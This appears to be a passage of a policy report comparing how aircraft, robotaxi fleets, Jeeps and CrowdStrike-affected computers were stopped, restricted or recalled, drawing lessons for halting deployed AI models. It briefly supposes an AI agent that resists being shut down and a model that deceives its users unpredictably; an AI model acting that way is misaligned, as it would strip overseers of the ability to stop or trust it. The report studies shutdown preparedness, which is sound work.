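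The alert came at a bad time, the end of the Thanksgiving holiday week in the United States. RNZ (2025) reported that some 3,000 A320-family jets were in the air around the time of the alert. But the repair was simple. Airbus estimated that it would take three person-hours per aircraft, and industry sources told RNZ it would take about two hours on most of them. A mechanic loaded the old software into one computer, checked the version number, and repeated the job on the second.

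Steven Greenway, who runs the Saudi airline Flyadeal, heard the news in Jeddah at about 9 pm, less than two hours after the order was signed. He was back at work half an hour later, according to Aaj News' *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall*. Wizz Air had finished its fixes by Saturday morning. American Airlines had four of 209 aircraft left to fix early that day, according to AirlineGeeks' *Airlines Begin Fleet Fixes After FAA A320 Directive*.

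Some airlines had far more affected aircraft than others. Turkish Airlines had eight among its 177 Airbus single-aisle jets. The Colombian airline Avianca had to update 124 of its 136 aircraft and stopped selling tickets for travel until 8 December. It had updated 51% of its A320 fleet by 29 November (Avianca, 2025). It eventually assigned more than 2,500 technicians to the work, and the disruption affected 42,939 passengers on 293 flights, according to Aerolatin News' *Avianca Successfully Completes Software Updates on 100% of Impacted A320 Fleet*.

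Some older aircraft could not take the software over a cable, so mechanics had to replace both computers with others that already had L103+. This step seemed likely to delay the fleet-wide fix. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 1,000 older jets needed new hardware, and RNZ's sources expected much longer waits for hundreds of aircraft. Yet by 1 December, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 aircraft that might have had the fault still needed modification (Airbus, 2025). Either mechanics swapped the computers much faster than expected, or the early estimates were too high.

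The second explanation is at least partly right, because nobody had an exact count at first. Aaj News reported that Airbus did not have complete, up-to-date information about which aircraft ran which software. American Airlines cut its count of affected aircraft from about 340 to 209 after Airbus clarified the criteria. Fewer than "around 6,000" aircraft therefore probably needed work, and dividing 100 by that figure doesn't give a reliable completion rate.

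The exact rate matters less for safety than it would in a car recall, because the aircraft still waiting on 1 December could not carry passengers. Delay during a grounding costs the airline money but doesn't put passengers at risk.

### Where the time went

| Case | First sign of danger to order | Order to fleet stopped or repaired |
|---|---|---|
| US airspace, 2001 | 59 minutes | 2.5 to 4.5 hours |
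| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 135 days (US order) | Hours |
| Boeing 737 MAX 9, 2024 | Less than a day | Hours |
| Airbus A320, 2025 | 29 days | 32 hours to the deadline; fewer than 100 aircraft unrepaired on 1 December |

In the A320 case, a faster repair would have reduced exposure only slightly. If all 6,000 aircraft had the fault and flew until the deadline, they accumulated about 182,000 aircraft-days of exposure after the JetBlue event, about 174,000 (96%) of them before the alert. An instant rollback would have removed only the other 4%, while finding the fault a week earlier would have removed nearly a quarter. The true numbers are smaller because fewer aircraft had the fault and airlines repaired most of them before the deadline, but those early repairs make the share before the alert even larger.

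Some of the 29 days were unavoidable, because one brief drop in height could have had many causes and testing the computers takes time. Airbus and the regulators acted before anyone had proved the cause. In July 2026, when EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order, the agency still described the computer fault only as a possible contributing factor. Airbus and the regulators therefore applied a lower standard of proof than the FAA did in March 2019, after two crashes and 346 deaths.

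One likely reason is that stopping the aircraft was less disruptive in 2025. Airbus had an earlier version that was known to work, so a regulator could order a stop and expect most aircraft back in service within a day. In 2018 a grounding would have lasted until Boeing finished its new software, and nobody knew when that would be. The MAX 9 grounding shows that a regulator can act without a ready remedy, although in that case the danger was obvious and the fleet was small. Four famous cases are too few to show how much each factor matters.

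The lesson for an AI company is to keep the last safe version of a model ready to run, because it is easier to decide early to stop a model when a rollback takes hours. At least for a hosted model, the company will probably know better than Airbus did which version each customer is using. But it may still need weeks to work out whether a strange incident is an isolated error or a fault in every copy.

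### Copies and pilots

Two features of aviation have no equivalent in AI once a model's weights are outside its maker's control. First, nobody can copy an aircraft, so a grounding of 6,000 A320s covers at most 6,000 aircraft, each with a serial number and a known operator. Second, an airline that defied the order would still need fuel and a runway, and controllers would see its aircraft. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, so a regulator would have no list of recipients for its order and no total against which to measure coverage, whatever its legal powers.

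The second is that pilots obey. They could lose their licences, they are on board themselves, and they generally want the aircraft repaired as much as the regulator does. United 93 is the exception, and it is the closer comparison for a model used by someone who means to do harm, or for an AI agent that resists being shut down. The order to land reached every part of the air traffic system within minutes that morning, but it was passengers who stopped the flight. Robotaxis have no pilots, so stopping a fleet depends on the company that runs it and on what the cars do when the command arrives.

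## Robotaxi fleets under recall and suspension

Robotaxis should be the easiest large fleet to stop, because one company owns every car, knows which software each one runs and can send commands to all of them. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, owns all its cars, so it has no other owners or dealers to notify when it recalls them.

The recall filings show that a robotaxi company can restrict its whole fleet within a day of deciding to. But the decision sometimes took weeks, and in two cases Waymo's cars kept making the same kind of mistake after all of them had received the repair.

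### Cruise: 22 days from crash to suspension

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Then it started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. Cruise said in its recall report that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which the car would normally move out of traffic. The car was moving to the side of the road, where it is usually safe to park.

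California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, effective immediately. Two days later, Cruise paused driverless driving in all its other cities. On 7 November, it reported a recall of 950 cars to install new software that would keep a car still after a crash like this one. The fleet had kept driving with the fault after the crash, for 22 days in California and 24 days elsewhere.

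Almost none of that time was spent detecting the problem. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise's staff tried to show the officials the full video over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging aloud. The DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and did not receive the rest until 13 October, which Cruise disputed. By the DMV's account, it took 11 days to get the evidence and another 11 to act.

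The DMV would have found it hard to impose anything narrower than a full suspension. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen only once in 10 million to 100 million miles, but such a crash could happen on any street, so the DMV had no obvious place or time of day to exclude. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its cars, and a regulator that distrusts a company's information can't easily rely on that company to design and monitor a narrower restriction. A government could face the same problem with an AI developer that holds the only records of how its model behaves.

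Cruise never resumed driverless rides, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. An operator that expects the same outcome from a suspension has a strong reason to play down an incident.

### Three Waymo recalls

Waymo's recalls involved narrower faults. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars on faster roads that might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove at speed into freeway lanes closed for construction.

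| Recall | Event | Restriction | Recall decision | Report to NHTSA | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (25E084), 3,067 vehicles | First known case 22 September 2025 | None recorded | 2 December 2025 | 10 December 2025 | New software, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads (26E026), 3,791 vehicles | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Restriction only; final remedy still in development in May |
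| Closed freeways (26E035), 3,871 vehicles | 11 and 19 April (Phoenix) and 18 May 2026 (San Francisco Bay Area) | Phoenix after the April cases; all freeways on 19 May | 8 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | New software, 16–29 June; freeway driving resumed from 25 June |

The reporting dates for the two 2026 recalls come from NHTSA's replies, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The submission dates on the published forms are a few days later.

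In all three filings, Waymo reported that 100% of the vehicles had the defect. An ordinary recall often includes many cars without the defect because the manufacturer doesn't know which ones got the bad part. Robotaxis with the same software have the same fault, and Waymo could list the affected cars from its own records. A company that hosts an AI model is in much the same position, since a flaw found in one conversation probably exists for every user of that version.

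As with Tesla's software recall of 2021, the recall dates are a poor guide to when the repair happened. Waymo finished the school-bus update 15 days before it decided to classify the update as a recall. In an earlier case, the gap was about six months. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed on 12 May 2025, covers 1,212 vehicles with software older than a release of 7 November 2024.

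### Restriction within a day, repair after weeks

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo changed the maps and weather rules for all 3,791 vehicles to keep them off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. When Waymo filed its report in May, it was still developing the final remedy.

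The closed-freeway case followed a similar course, except that Waymo's first restriction did not prevent further incidents. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these cases on 20 April and restricted freeway driving. That restriction applied only to Phoenix, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The committee met the next day and took the whole fleet off freeways.

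Waymo began sending out new software 28 days later, and it took 41 days in total for every car to get it. The restriction therefore removed the danger about six weeks earlier than the repair could have, and city trips continued as before.

A restriction is faster mainly because nobody has to understand the fault first. To keep a car off the freeway, Waymo needs to know only that the trouble occurs on freeways. The FAA similarly grounded the 737 MAX 9 long before anyone had explained the missing panel. A restriction is also easier to check, because it is easier to tell whether a car is on a freeway than whether it will recognise the next construction zone, which nobody can be sure of until the car meets one. The developer of a hosted AI model can likewise turn off a feature, such as web browsing, well before anyone knows why the model misuses it.

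Waymo also seems to have settled in advance who makes which decision. Its Field Safety Committee can restrict the fleet immediately, while a separate Safety Board decides on recalls. The board first reviewed the freeway problem on 1 June, asked for more information and decided a week later. If the restriction had required the board's decision, the cars could have stayed on the freeways for 20 more days.

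The failed first attempt in Phoenix shows the risk of restricting cars only where a fault has already appeared. Cars missed signs in one region and drove between cones in the other, but Waymo eventually treated both problems as one defect. A local restriction makes sense when the cause is local, such as bad map data for one road, but it leaves the rest of the fleet exposed when the cause may be in software that every car shares.

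### School-bus violations after the update

The school-bus filing is the only one of the three that records no restriction. Waymo traced the fault to a new software release and an existing feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release, dated 20 August 2025, reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on.

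The first known case was on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports. On 30 October, 38 days after the first known case, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule. The last car received it on 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

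Waymo spent the other 18 days testing the fix and installing it in stages. It has a link to every car, so it could perhaps have installed the fix overnight. Going slowly is a sensible precaution against a bad update, like the one that made Teslas brake at random, but it leaves the old fault in the cars that are updated last. The last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November, during the rollout.

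Rolling back to the previous version might have been quicker. The behaviour appeared only with the August release, so a rollback would presumably have stopped it, though it would also have removed any improvements in that release. The filing mentions no rollback. Engineers may not have known that the August release was responsible until they found the cause in October.

Violations continued after every car was updated. Austin's school district reported another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The NTSB is investigating cases that occurred in the city on 12 and 14 January 2026. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving when pupils usually travel to and from school, a restriction much like the one for floods. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned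 to.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the violations the agency had identified came after Waymo reported the update complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA had opened the same kind of inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot recall in 2024.

The update may have cut the rate of violations sharply even though most of the known cases came after it. Only eight weeks separate the first known case from the end of the update, while the period afterwards was much longer and the fleet was growing. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is missing from the public record, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, so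 later changes may have worked, although citations cover only the violations that the authorities noticed and pursued. The later cases may also have a different cause, which NHTSA is trying to find out, but that would hardly change the danger to a child crossing in front of the bus.

### Closed freeways again in autumn 2026

The June software for closed freeways had a similar history. Waymo designed it to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. Every car had it by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

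On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The department noted that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May cases (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The order became public on 17 November. Waymo said that day that it had also paused freeway driving in its other markets (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). It had offered freeway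 driving in five of its 13 operating areas, including two in California (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

Waymo acted more slowly in the autumn than in May. In May it took the fleet off freeways the day after the Bay Area incidents. In the autumn, 41 days passed between the start of the new series and the state's order, and Waymo's cars were still entering closed lanes four days after the Burlingame incident. The link to the cars worked as well in November as in May, but the decision to act took longer. Perhaps this was because seven cars making the same mistake on one day is an obvious pattern, while eight incidents over five weeks can look like bad luck. Waymo may also have had more confidence in software it had just repaired.

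On 19 November Waymo filed two new recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One covers intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had already finished the update for this problem on 6 November. The other recall covers closed freeway lanes. Waymo has not finished a remedy for that problem, so its cars are staying off freeways for now.

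News reports differ on which of these recalls covers 4,488 vehicles. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, applies the figure to the recall over closed lanes. AiSeek's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban* (2026), an automated news summary, applies it to the recall over hand signals. Both are probably right. Rivers, drawing on the recall documents, concludes that each recall appears to cover the entire driverless fleet, which would explain why the other two reports give the same figure. Adding the two counts would then count each car twice.

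Waymo itself decided when its cars were ready to return to the freeways in June. This time, in California, it must first show the DMV that its corrections work. That is a harder test than showing that every car has the new software, but a reasonable one, because two earlier updates reached the whole fleet without ending the violations.

### The argument for leaving the city service running

Waymo's safety record is the best argument against stopping the whole fleet. The company calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 95% fewer serious ones, Potter reports. On those figures, Waymo's cars would have 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100, so moving every passenger to an ordinary car would add 82. The real increase would be smaller, because some people would take a train or stay at home, but a full stop could plausibly injure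 more people than it protected.

Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it chose to recall the school-bus software. When the company announced that recall, its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, also cited a rate of pedestrian injury crashes twelve times lower than that of human drivers, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*.

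The figures are Waymo's own, and they are averages. The cars can have a low overall crash rate and still do worse than people in one situation, such as a closed lane with workers in it. The record is probably also weaker evidence about freeways than about city streets, because Waymo opened its service to freeways only in 2025. The absence of any collision in the eleven autumn incidents is weak reassurance. Even if each incident had carried a one-in-five chance of a collision, there would still be about a 9% chance of no collisions in all eleven.

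So the record supports California's decision to close the freeways and leave the city service alone. The case for such a partial restriction holds only when someone can identify where the danger lies. Waymo could link its problems with closed lanes and floods to a kind of road. Similarly, if an AI model gives dangerous answers in one subject, its developer may be able to block that subject. But Cruise's fault could appear after a crash on any street, which made it hard to contain by restricting where the cars drove. A model that deceives its users in unpredictable ways would be just as hard to contain with a partial restriction.

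### California's two-minute order

The DMV's orders came days or weeks after the events that prompted them, but a fire crew that sees a robotaxi driving towards its hoses needs something faster. Since 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 California law, has allowed emergency officials to send a robotaxi company a message that marks out an area. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. The company must also run an emergency telephone line and equip its cars so that officials at the scene can speak to a remote operator. Police can send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to ticket.

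This removes much of the delay in the decision. The official doesn't have to prove a defect or wait for a department in Sacramento to review a permit. The person who sees the danger can trigger the order, whereas workplace inspectors have to go through a federal court. The company has no discretion to weigh the request against its safety record.

The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction, however, and a car stuck in a blocked street may need much longer to get out. The order also covers only a particular area, so it cannot replace a recall or a suspended permit when cars have a dangerous fault and can go on driving everywhere else. It also depends on the company being able to direct its cars at that moment, and the company may not be able to. A blackout in San Francisco and an outage in Wuhan both left robotaxis standing in traffic.

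## Accidental mass stoppages and the harm they did

Nobody switches off a whole fleet in use to test the effects, so the best evidence on the harm of stopping comes from accidents. Robotaxis stopped in traffic without being told to in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan three months later. A faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and another faulty update cut the power in moving Jeeps in October 2025. The harm depended mostly on where the machines stopped and how hard they were to restart.

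### Stopping in moving traffic

On the evening of 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports of driverless cars stopped in the middle of the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. A traffic officer said that at least 100 had stopped (Reuters, 2026). Baidu had more than 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), so roughly a tenth of its fleet there had stopped.

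One passenger's car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road, and a trip that usually takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic passing by, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. His calls to customer service went unanswered. Another passenger said that his calls through the car's emergency button kept getting cut off and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Police reported no injuries, but other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

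The cars probably lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives this explanation, and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

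If that explanation is right, the cars could still see and steer, and could have pulled over without help. Stopping dead makes sense for one car that has lost its cameras and can't drive safely anywhere, but much less sense for 100 cars that have lost only their connection. The industry uses "minimal risk condition" for the state a robotaxi should reach when it can't continue, which is close to what this report means by a safe state. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, has pushed for years to set a minimum standard for that term. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably be rated as less than fully driverless. A Chinese national standard, completed in draft in June 2026, would require a car to handle a lost connection on its own.

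Baidu suspended its Wuhan robotaxi service the day after one evening's failure and restarted it four months later, in August, mainly in outlying districts. In April the central government also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, so companies could not add cars, start new tests or expand to more cities (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Robotaxis already working in other cities kept running during the freeze. Permits were available again by late July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*).

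The Jeep stoppages were even worse because the vehicles lost power while moving. The update went out on 10 October 2025, according to WardsAuto. It could interrupt communication between the car's mobile-data unit and the computer that controls the hybrid drive, and that computer might then restart on the road without warning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) covers 24,238 Wrangler plug-in hybrids, which the manufacturer, FCA US, identified from its update records.

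FCA opened an investigation on 14 October, four days after the update. NHTSA phoned the same day to report more than 200 complaints. FCA knew of no crashes or injuries. Luck and the drivers probably both helped, since drivers could still try to steer a powerless car to the roadside.

### Seventy assistants for a whole fleet

The San Francisco stoppage began with a fire at an electrical substation on 20 December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before crossing and waits for the answer.

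This worked for several hours. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But at about 5 pm the requests rose far above their usual number and the answers slowed, according to Waymo's filing with California's utilities regulator (2026). Some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

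Queues like this can build up quickly once requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose a company has ten remote workers who each answer one request a minute. If the cars send nine requests a minute, nobody waits long. If they send twelve, a third more, the queue grows by two every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 12 minutes. In practice the queue would eventually level off, because a waiting car sends no new requests, but by then much of the fleet would be standing still.

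The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Its fleet numbered about 3,000 cars, of which 829 drove in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 pm. That staffing is enough only if few cars need help at the same time. Smith also notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who answer requests in the order they arrive may clear a car to move while the car blocking it is still waiting for help.

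Waymo's phone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie reached a Waymo executive almost immediately, but a city can't rely on its mayor to call the company whenever a car blocks a street.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, about two per car, according to the regulator. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the regulator's figure is the number of stops. Some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. More than 96% of all the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

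A few badly placed cars did the most serious harm. At least three directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Most of the stops harmed nobody, so an average for the fleet would obscure these cases.

Waymo told the hearing that it did not cancel trips at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The utility's forecasts of when power would return had also been too optimistic. Both are fair reasons for waiting, but by 5:55 pm the staff who had to help clear the streets were already overloaded. Waymo had begun returning cars to its depots at about 3 pm because its own buildings were losing power. Suspending the service at that point would presumably have been much easier.

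Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to notify its cars that a district has lost power, so that they send fewer requests for help. Reducing the need for help is probably a better remedy than hiring, since few companies will pay all year for staff they need only in the worst hour.

### A correction that crashed computers could not receive

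CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs in the kernel, the innermost part of the Windows operating system. The company frequently sends Falcon small files describing new kinds of attack. It released a faulty one at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

The new file used 21 inputs, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. When the program looked for the twenty-first, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier tests missed the mismatch because the test files accepted any value for the last input, so the program never had to read it.

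Withdrawing the file protected every computer that connected after 05:27, but did not fix those that had already crashed. Falcon's driver loads early in start-up to catch attacks that begin then, so an affected computer crashed again when it restarted, before it could fetch the corrected file. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone had to go to each machine and repair it by hand.

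Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. If a technician needed 15 minutes to fix each one, the repairs alone would have taken more than two million hours. A House Committee on Homeland Security letter to CrowdStrike's chief executive (2024) cites reports that recovery could take millions of hours of manual labour. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the release, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was close to complete.

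The CrowdStrike outage led airlines to cancel 3,000 flights and delay 11,800 others, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. The best measurements come from hospitals, because Tully and colleagues were already scanning hospital networks from outside to detect cyberattacks. They found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most services recovered within six hours, but 7.8% were down for more than 48.

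These scans can't establish that CrowdStrike caused every failure, but the timing is hard to explain without the update. One of the team's two methods detected an average of six failures a day in the two weeks before the update and 128 on the day itself. The scans didn't measure harm to patients, and it is unknown whether anyone died because a doctor could not open a record.

The Jeep update, by contrast, left its control channel working. A car whose hybrid computer had restarted could apparently still receive instructions. By the time FCA filed its recall report, a week after the update, it had made a temporary correction by changing a setting on its own systems. The company was still working on the final remedy, but it could prevent further power failures without sending anyone to the 24,238 vehicles.

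CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and lets customers choose when to receive them. This makes another accidental mass crash much less likely, but it would also slow down a deliberate stop sent the same way, because a command that waits for test results and customers' consent can't reach everyone in an hour. A company that wants both staged releases and a fast stop needs a separate route for emergency commands. A mistake sent through that route would reach every machine at once, so the route should probably carry only a few simple commands that engineers have tested in advance.

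### AI models in hospitals, banks and software pipelines

When a hosted AI model fails, its customers avoid most of the repair work that followed the CrowdStrike crash. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or slowed badly between 3:16 pm and 7:38 pm Pacific time, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024). The faulty software was on OpenAI's computers, so customers presumably only had to wait for the company to fix it.

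OpenAI's engineers had a harder time. After they installed a new monitoring program, thousands of machines began sending resource-intensive requests to the *control plane*, the software that manages the company's clusters of computers. *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (Willison, 2024) quotes the company as saying that these requests overwhelmed the control plane. Waymo's cars had overwhelmed their remote assistants in much the same way. The engineers needed the control plane to remove the program but could not reach it. *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (Surfing Complexity, 2024), a blog post on software failures, compares this with Facebook's 2021 outage, when engineers had similar problems.

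In OpenAI's case, the services and the tools for managing them went down together. A fault that locked engineers out while a dangerous model kept running would be worse, and hosting the model does not rule that out. A provider can guard against this by keeping a second way to stop the model, such as cutting the network connection to the computers it runs on. A company that relies on AI agents to install its software updates faces a similar risk. If it stops the agents, it may be unable to install the replacement unless its staff can still do so by hand.

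Whether an AI model has a safe state depends on what it is doing. Stopping a chatbot in the middle of an answer rarely hurts anyone. An agent that only drafts code can also stop at any time, because the draft has no effect until someone accepts it. But an agent that stops while converting a company's live database may leave some records in the old format and the rest in the new.

For decades, bank databases have treated a transfer as a single step, so money can't leave one account without reaching the other. An agent that makes transfers through such a system can stop safely between them. But a longer job, such as closing a dead customer's accounts at several institutions, has no such protection unless someone builds it. As in Wuhan, a rule to stop immediately may be worse than a rule to finish the current step and then stop, unless the step itself is the danger.

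In hospitals, the risk is more that staff won't notice a stoppage. If a model that monitors patients' readings stops without raising an alarm, staff may take the lack of warnings to mean that patients are well. Tully and colleagues also note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their computers. Working without them is associated with more medical errors.

Overloaded human support is probably the most widespread of these problems, because it can arise wherever a model has taken over work that people used to do. Suppose a bank's model settles 950 of the 1,000 customer enquiries it receives each hour and passes the other 50 to staff. If the model stops, the staff get all 1,000, twenty times their normal load, and the bank can't train new people that afternoon. The bank would do well to decide beforehand which enquiries come first, since a late answer about a stolen card costs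 money and one about a mortgage does little harm. Meanwhile, its technicians would be calling the model's provider at the same time as those of all the provider's other customers.

### What rehearsal could change

All these stoppages were unplanned and came without notice. A provider that plans to stop a model can warn hospitals, let agents finish their current step and bring in extra staff. Waymo's response in San Francisco partly illustrates the difference. When it eventually suspended its service, it told its cars to pull over, park and return to the depots in waves, so that they would not add to the congestion. This was much better than leaving them waiting in an intersection, and the company could have prepared for it before the lights failed.

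In an emergency, though, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid, the provider can't give hospitals a week to prepare. Rehearsal would then help mainly with the parts that need no notice, such as a safe way for agents to stop, a list of urgent work for staff to take over, and a control channel that still works when the main one fails. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for similar planning for robotaxis, covering lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. In late 2024, a US transport advisory committee recommended "break-the-glass plans" for emergencies, but the government has since disbanded the committee.

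These accidents may exaggerate the harm of stopping, because harmless mass stoppages seldom lead to public hearings or studies in medical journals. But they may also understate the harm of a complete stoppage, because each affected only part of a system. About one in ten of Wuhan's robotaxis were reported stranded, and fewer than 1% of the world's Windows machines received CrowdStrike's bad file. When one hospital's computers fail, it can sometimes send patients to another. If most hospitals used the same model and its provider stopped it everywhere, there might be no unaffected hospital nearby. The damage could then grow faster than the number of machines stopped, but none of these cases was large enough to test this.

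The evidence so far suggests that stopping widely used machines without preparation causes hours or days of disruption and puts some people in danger, such as the patient waiting for that ambulance. This harm is a strong reason to prefer a narrower restriction when a fault is minor and its location is known, but a weak reason to leave a model running when doing so could lead to a catastrophe, especially since preparation can prevent some of the harm.

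The repairs also had the cooperation of CrowdStrike's customers, which a deliberate stop may lack. They worked through the night to carry out the company's instructions because they wanted their computers back. When a maker disables a product on purpose, its owners want it back just as much, but they may be very unwilling to follow the maker's instructions.

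## Products disabled from a distance, and users who kept them running

Between 2016 and 2026, companies disabled phones, web software, farm machines, solar equipment and satellite terminals that other people were using. Many of those users wanted to keep using them, and some managed to. Shutdowns were most effective when the product could not work without the company's network. A phone or a solar inverter can run without its maker, so users could sometimes avoid a shutdown by staying offline or going back to older software. In one case, a mobile carrier at first refused to pass on the disabling command.

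### Samsung's last phones and a reluctant carrier

Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone twice in the autumn of 2016 because the batteries could overheat, first in the original phones and then in their replacements. By 9 December US owners had returned more than 93% of the phones, according to Samsung. Kastrenakes (2016), in The Verge, put the remainder at about 133,000, which implies that Samsung had recalled about 1.9 million in the United States.

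That is far better than the 65.8% average for US car recalls, and it took months rather than over a year. But owners could get their money back, or $100 extra if they bought another Samsung phone. Airlines also refused to carry the Note 7.

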